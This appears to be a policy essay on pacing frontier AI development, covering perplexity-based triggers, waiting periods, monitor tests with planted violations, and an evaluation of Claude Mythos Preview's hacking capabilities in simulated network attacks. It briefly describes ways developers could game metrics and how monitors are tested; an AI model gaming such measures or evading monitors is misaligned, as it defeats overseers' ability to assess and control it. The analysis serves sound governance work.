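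*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate, because greater confidence in right answers also lowers the score. For example, on a set of yes-or-no questions, one model might give the right answer a probability of 51 per cent every time. It is always right, and its log-perplexity is 0.67. Another might give the right answer 99 per cent on nine questions out of ten but only 40 per cent on the tenth. It is wrong a tenth of the time, yet its log-perplexity is 0.10.

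According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki also acknowledges that log-perplexity has a floor above zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. If it is 0.50, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes a third of the removable error. If it is 0.65, the same fall removes two thirds. Equal steps on the scale may therefore represent larger gains in ability as log-perplexity approaches the floor, so the stopping places would have to get closer together.

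Finally, a developer could cheat. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing one, which makes its perplexity infinite however capable it is. He suspects that less obvious tricks exist. An auditor could briefly retrain the model on ordinary text before measuring its perplexity, which would undo the crude versions.

Log-perplexity is a good early warning inside one company, where the test text and the way it is split into tokens can stay the same. It isn't ready to be the sole basis of an industry limit, and Pachocki does not propose using it alone. Anthropic prefers capability tests, but Mowshowitz complains that the company has not named a concrete alternative.

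### A wait before the next generation

Amodei's speed limit would apply without anyone having to prove that a model was dangerous. He wants a line somewhere between routine uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, and full recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after a company trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities", it could not use that model to make later frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Testers would get some time with the model before the company could use it for that purpose.

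The likely effect is modest. Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by about one month. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of future progress, so they are not independent.

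The delay is short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If time horizons double every four months, a model two months behind the newest can handle tasks about 70 per cent as long, and one 14 days behind can handle tasks about 92 per cent as long. A stricter version, from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research, and those could handle tasks about 21 per cent as long.

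In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's figures show that a 60-day wait adds about 2.1 days of delay for each day waited. At that rate, a year's delay would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, because the delay added per day is already lower for a 60-day wait than for a 14-day wait, which adds 2.6 days for each day waited.

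Anthropic's 14-day trial covers any new model that advances the frontier, but exempts work on safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the trial. The company may also drop it, since Amodei calls its voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Tech Trenches compares the trial to a file of instructions that a coding agent can ignore.

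*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more enforceable version. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each version of the model, a short fingerprint calculated from its weights. For a set number of days afterward, the company could use that version internally only to test its safety. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the developer could not register a weak version and then use a stronger one. The developer would face a penalty for wrongly claiming that a model was not capable enough to be covered. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to fight a harmful model that was already loose.

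The developer could keep training a model during the wait. annawang considered forbidding this too, but thought a ban would encourage companies to save fewer versions for testing.

### Thresholds without numbers

Amodei wants to use capability thresholds to control the pace of the whole industry. The government would block a model that passed a threshold unless the developer's safety and security had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds and does not suggest where they should be set.

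Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He accepts that the government should be able to block models, but thinks that disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A cap needs fewer judgements, though better algorithms would steadily weaken it. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with an even simpler measure, a temporary ban on improving frontier models. One way to enforce the ban would be to make companies use all their computing power to run models instead of developing them.

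OpenAI answered Amodei by proposing "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI thinks the test for the first limit should be whether people can still monitor the model.

That condition is sensible, since other safeguards depend on monitoring. But the proposal gives no number and names no enforcer, so a company could endorse it without changing anything. Judging a model "relative to people" also requires a scale that includes people. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, but log-perplexity compares a model only with other models, while an IQ score compares a person with other people. Amodei has only an enforcer in mind, OpenAI has only a measure, and neither has a threshold.

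### Writing a trigger

A usable rule specifies what to measure, where the threshold lies, how much margin to leave for error, who decides, what restriction follows, what ends it, and when to review the rule. The table shows these for a rule on using new models in AI research. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | The model's score on an index of many benchmarks, with a fixed harness and budget |
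| Threshold | 6 points above the most capable model that the developer has already had cleared |
| Margin for error | 2 points, so the rule applies from 4 points above |
| Who decides | Outside evaluators assigned by a government agency; the developer can appeal, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile |
| What follows | The developer may not use the model to improve later models, but may test it and use it for safety projects that the evaluators approve |
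| What ends the restriction | At least 60 days have passed, and the developer's monitors have caught all 300 violations that the evaluators hid in agents' records |
| Review | Every six months and after any serious incident; changes apply only to models whose training has not begun |

The threshold compares a new model with the last one cleared rather than the last one trained, so a developer can't avoid triggering it by making many small improvements. The index is available only once a model is nearly finished, so to get earlier notice, the rules could require the developer to tell the evaluators when the log-perplexity of a model in pretraining falls 0.02 below that of the last cleared model.

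The margin allows for measurement error. If the index has a standard error of 1.2 points, a model that is really 6 points better will score less than 4 points better only about 5 per cent of the time. The drawback is that some models with smaller gains will also have to wait. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, a leading developer would reach the 4-point threshold about every three months.

The condition for ending a restraint needs as much care as the condition for starting it. Anthropic's delay to its next model lasts until the company is satisfied, and no outsider can check that. A restraint that lasts "until AI is safe" has a similar problem, because nobody could ever show that the condition had been met. The condition in the example is narrower, so a developer can meet it and an evaluator can verify it. If the monitors catch all 300 hidden violations, the evaluators can be 95 per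 cent confident that the monitors miss fewer than about 1 in 100 violations of that kind. The result doesn't depend on how the model behaves when it suspects a test, because the evaluators write the violations themselves. It is weaker evidence about kinds of violation that the evaluators didn't think of.

Letting a developer retry the test would weaken the condition. Monitors that miss 1 violation in 100 have a 5 per cent chance of catching all 300, but a 22 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five tries. The rule should therefore require a new set of violations for each attempt and a larger set after each failure. If a developer hasn't passed after six months, the agency should have to publish its reasons for keeping the restriction. That would stop a temporary rule from becoming permanent because nobody revisited it.

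The review clause prevents surprise at an impressive test result from changing the threshold for the model being tested. Alarmed officials could tighten the threshold only for future models, and a company with a valuable model could not have it raised to let that model through. If the result reveals an immediate danger, officials would need a separate emergency power to stop the model.

Anyone proposing a trigger can also check how it would have applied in the past before it affects any product. The index rose 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the example rule could have applied to OpenAI up to four times in 13 months, with about 240 days of waiting in all. The rule allows testing from the first day, so it would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, which happened during a test. It would need a companion rule on how securely a developer must isolate a model before testing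 it.

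## A worked judgement: Claude Mythos Preview

In June 2026, Amodei argued for going beyond disclosure rules because the dangers had become clear enough for lawmakers to target. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two months earlier. He wrote that it proved "beyond doubt" that AI models were now strategically important tools for nations. Outsiders tested the model early and months of evidence have built up since, so we can check each premise and then ask which measures the premises supported.

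### What Anthropic claimed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company did not plan to sell to the public. Anthropic said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine.

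Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company's greatest concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and join those into a complete chain, rather than its ability to find flaws.

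All of these people work for Anthropic, which had several reasons to make the model sound formidable. Partners would pay for it once their free credits ran out. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that the company filed a draft for its share offering in early June and released Claude Fable 5, its first public Mythos-class model, the same week as Amodei's essay. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends reading all such announcements as advertising. But a company that withholds its best model also gives up sales, and some people with nothing to sell agreed with withholding it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

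### Was the gain real?

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, so success or failure on one or two of them can change the estimate a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that most reasonable changes to the statistical method would also lower recent estimates. The bottom of the interval is below the roughly 12 hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, so METR's result alone doesn't establish that Mythos Preview was any better.

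Hacking tests leave much less doubt. In capture-the-flag challenges, a player breaks into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time at expert level, a level at which no model had completed a challenge before April 2025. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a single scale, on which the model was well ahead of every earlier one.

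Some sceptics relied on a benchmark that could not measure how much the model had improved. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compared the model's 83.1 per cent on CyberGym with 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6 and called this "solid incremental progress". CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known software flaws. Epoch AI found about 5 per cent of its problems too vague to solve reliably and suspects that the practical ceiling is below 95 per cent, which left little room for a higher score.

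Epoch AI sees a clear leap in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws, but not in its ability to find them. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for much of the searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than those tools. Mozilla, however, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

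In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The evidence doesn't justify that much certainty. His statement also doesn't refute the claim that Mythos is better at exploiting flaws, which was Anthropic's main reason for holding the model back.

### Was it unforeseen?

When METR published its estimate in May, some people took it as a sign that progress had outpaced all previous trends. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the figure concerned only software tasks and a 50 per cent success rate, which is a low bar for useful work. He also pointed to a graph of Epoch's general Capabilities Index by the technology writer Ramez Naam, in which the model was "not actually far off trend".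 Epoch had not yet published an official score, so the model's score on the graph was an outsider's estimate.

METR's own series supports him. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours and came out two months before Mythos Preview. If time horizons double every four months, Mythos Preview's should be about 17 hours. AISI calculates that METR's horizons at an 80 per cent success rate doubled every 4.2 months excluding Mythos Preview and every 4 months including it.

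Two forecasts from the time of the announcement differed widely. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, converted the model's benchmark gains into a time horizon of 87 hours. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used the past relation between benchmark scores and time horizons to predict 16 hours. METR's interval includes 16 hours but not 87. Donahue's forecast was still only a modest success, because METR tested an early version of the model and its estimate was a minimum.

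Mythos Preview's hacking skill, however, was well above trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February it revised that to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI used a success rate of 80 per cent, so Marcus's complaint about a low success threshold doesn't apply here.

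The gap is too large for small measurement errors to explain. AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, a cyber time horizon of 16 minutes. If that model was on the trend, the 4.7-month doubling time implied a horizon of about 40 minutes by April. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Nobody can say how far above the trend it was, because AISI has no harder tasks in that set and had timed few people on the long ones. AISI also made its February estimate internally and published it only in May, so outsiders have to trust AISI about when it was made.

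On Epoch AI's scale, the model was about 7 months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Marcus and AISI can both be right, because a model can be close to trend in general ability and far above it in one skill. Premise 1 holds for hacking but has little support for AI capability as a whole. Anyone who had scheduled defences by the old trend had about 7 months less than planned.

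### Did it show danger?

The best evidence comes from a simulated attack that AISI calls The Last Ones. The attacker must complete 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

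By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where every earlier model had failed.

With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The average number of steps is a more reliable measure than the number of complete attacks, and the newer version's success at Cooling Tower is further evidence that it really was stronger.

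The simulations were also easier than most real targets. AISI placed the model inside the network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether it could break into well-defended ones. "Beyond doubt" was therefore too strong for a claim about national security, though many small businesses, clinics and local councils have weakly defended networks.

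The day after the announcement, Marcus had made a similar point in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that Anthropic had switched off sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't damage the rest of the machine. Later tests partly address this objection. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, with the standard protections on, and Mythos Preview did better than any other model. But an attacker who succeeds on that test is still inside the browser's sandbox, and Anthropic had supported the benchmark's development.

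None of these tests measured uplift. They establish a dangerous ability, which makes premise 2 likely without showing how much expected harm rose.

Premise 3 rests largely on Anthropic's word. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic began selling Fable 5 to the public. Either its engineers had made very quick progress or the company had accepted a lower standard. An outside test of Fable 5's safeguards, published before the release, would have shown which.

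### Harm and repair since April

So far there is little sign of harm from the flaws Mythos Preview found. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 1,061 publicly listed flaws that people had found with AI tools. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the same as the rate for all flaws. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that Project Glasswing had led to 126 public listings and one confirmed attack. At the ordinary rate, we would expect about two.

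These figures are less comforting than they look, because they cover flaws that defenders found and announced, whereas the fear was that attackers would find flaws and keep them secret. Anthropic had also kept the model from most attackers, so we should expect little harm whether or not the model was dangerous. Attackers are meanwhile getting faster. Half of the flaws they exploit are now first attacked within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier, though Joos gives no evidence that AI is the cause.

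GPT-5.5 is a better test, because OpenAI was selling it to the public by May. It matched the early version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and no catastrophe followed. That counts against the most alarming predictions, though less so if OpenAI's filters blocked the people who tried to misuse it, or if Epoch AI is right that GPT-5.5 was much worse at building attacks than the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners.

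The benefit to defenders is real but hard to measure. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14 per cent. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

In September, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, examined Anthropic's public record of its open-source findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of 26,153 findings, he counted 202 as fixed, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. People had yet to check most of the findings, and fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of a sample as serious, but the maintainers agreed about only 51.3 per cent of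 the same flaws. The total benefit is certainly larger than 202 repairs, because this record leaves out the partners' repairs to their own products. But in open-source software, most of the time gained by restricting the release had passed before anyone could fix what the model found.

### What the evidence supported

**Limited release.** On 7 April, outsiders had little to go on beyond Anthropic's account and a few repaired flaws whose details they could check. That was enough to justify a short delay, because a decision to withhold a model, unlike an attack, can be reversed. AISI's results soon confirmed the central claim about attacks on weak networks. How long the restriction should have lasted depends on how soon a rival would sell an equally capable model, as an invented example shows.

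Suppose that selling Claude Mythos Preview openly would have added $500 million a month to the damage from cyberattacks until someone else sold an equally capable model. Suppose also that withholding it costs $200 million a month in lost sales and in defensive work that excluded firms could have done. A two-month restriction then costs $400 million. It prevents $1 billion of damage if no equally capable model goes on sale in that time, but only $250 million if one does after two weeks. The restriction breaks even if one goes on sale after 24 days.

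So the verdict depends on whether GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos Preview. On AISI's simulation, it matched the early version of Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's scale, it was about four months of progress behind the partners' version, which suggests the restriction still had some value after GPT-5.5 went on sale. Any repairs made in the meantime add to that value, because they keep protecting people after a rival catches up.

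The evidence is strongest for **mandatory testing**, which is the best part of Amodei's argument. METR and AISI could test the model only because Anthropic let them, and a less willing company could have refused. A disclosure law would not have blocked a sale either, however worrying the test results were.

The case also shows that a testing law should require tests of the version the company intends to release, because AISI's first results came from a weaker version than the one partners received. Even Marcus, who felt the public had been "played", thought the demonstration proved a need to get "our regulatory and technical house in order".

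But Mythos Preview's results are evidence about hacking. Amodei also wanted compulsory tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". The hacking results don't show that they will, and the only large trial of beginners in a laboratory found that older models had no clear effect. The argument for testing in those areas is that tests are fairly cheap and nobody knows whether the models are dangerous there.

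A licensing authority would have needed a standard for refusing models, and we can't tell from the results which to choose. It would have kept both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 off the market if it had refused every model that could take over an undefended simulated network, but let both through if it had refused only models proven to succeed against defended networks. GPT-5.5 has been on sale for months without a disaster, so the first standard looks too strict, unless the filters prevented one.

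A narrow rule has better support. It would bar a developer from selling a model with a proven ability to carry out attacks until outsiders have tested its safeguards. In April, that rule would have required what Anthropic did voluntarily. It would have made more difference to OpenAI in the spring and to Anthropic in June. Requiring a licence to train a model would have been little use. By Anthropic's account, the model's hacking skill came from its general ability at coding and reasoning, so officials might have found no reason in a training plan to refuse a licence.

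**A field-wide pause.** By late May, two developers had models that could complete AISI's attack, and one of the developers said that nobody had adequate safeguards. Those are the conditions under which a dangerous ability can justify slowing the whole field, so a supporter of a pause did have an argument.

The argument fails because a pause in training would neither have taken existing models out of use nor fixed the flaws in the software. There were too few people to check and repair code, and a developer can help with that by paying for more of them. There was also no sign yet that attacks were rising faster than defences could improve. In June, Amodei wrote that stronger measures might become necessary, but he did not ask for a pause either. He gave biology as an example because attackers have a greater advantage there than in computing.

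### Where a fair judge could differ

Two careful people could accept every figure above and still disagree, mostly about what the missing tests would have shown. Someone who thinks most networks resemble AISI's simulation will worry more than someone who thinks ordinary security tools would have stopped the model early. They may also differ about how much to trust Anthropic's statement that no safeguard was good enough, because the statement admitted a weakness but also made the company's restricted release look responsible.

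| If this one fact had been different | Measure affected | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model had also beaten actively defended networks | Licence for release | Strong case for refusing open sale, to OpenAI as well if GPT-5.5 had done the same |
| Outsiders had tried hard to break the model's filters and failed | Limited release | General sale with monitoring would have been reasonable in April |
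| GPT-5.5 had been no better than Opus 4.6 | Limited release | A longer restriction would have been worthwhile, and the case for rules covering the whole industry weaker |
| Maintainers had fixed most reported flaws within weeks | Limited release | Much greater benefit from each month of delay |
| Attacks had surged after GPT-5.5 went on sale | Field-wide pause | A halt to new releases would have been defensible; a halt to training would still have needed evidence that the next models would make things worse |

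Withholding the model was a sound decision given what people knew in April, even though maintainers later made less use of the time than Anthropic had hoped. Nobody outside the companies could know then that GPT-5.5 would match the early version's score within weeks. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence came out on 11 June, a day after Amodei's essay, and the figures on attacks and repairs followed between July and September.

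Amodei's conclusion now has better support than the evidence he gave for it. The breach of Hugging Face in July is a much stronger reason for binding rules than an attack on an undefended simulation. However, his June proposal would not have stopped the breach, because it covered only releases.
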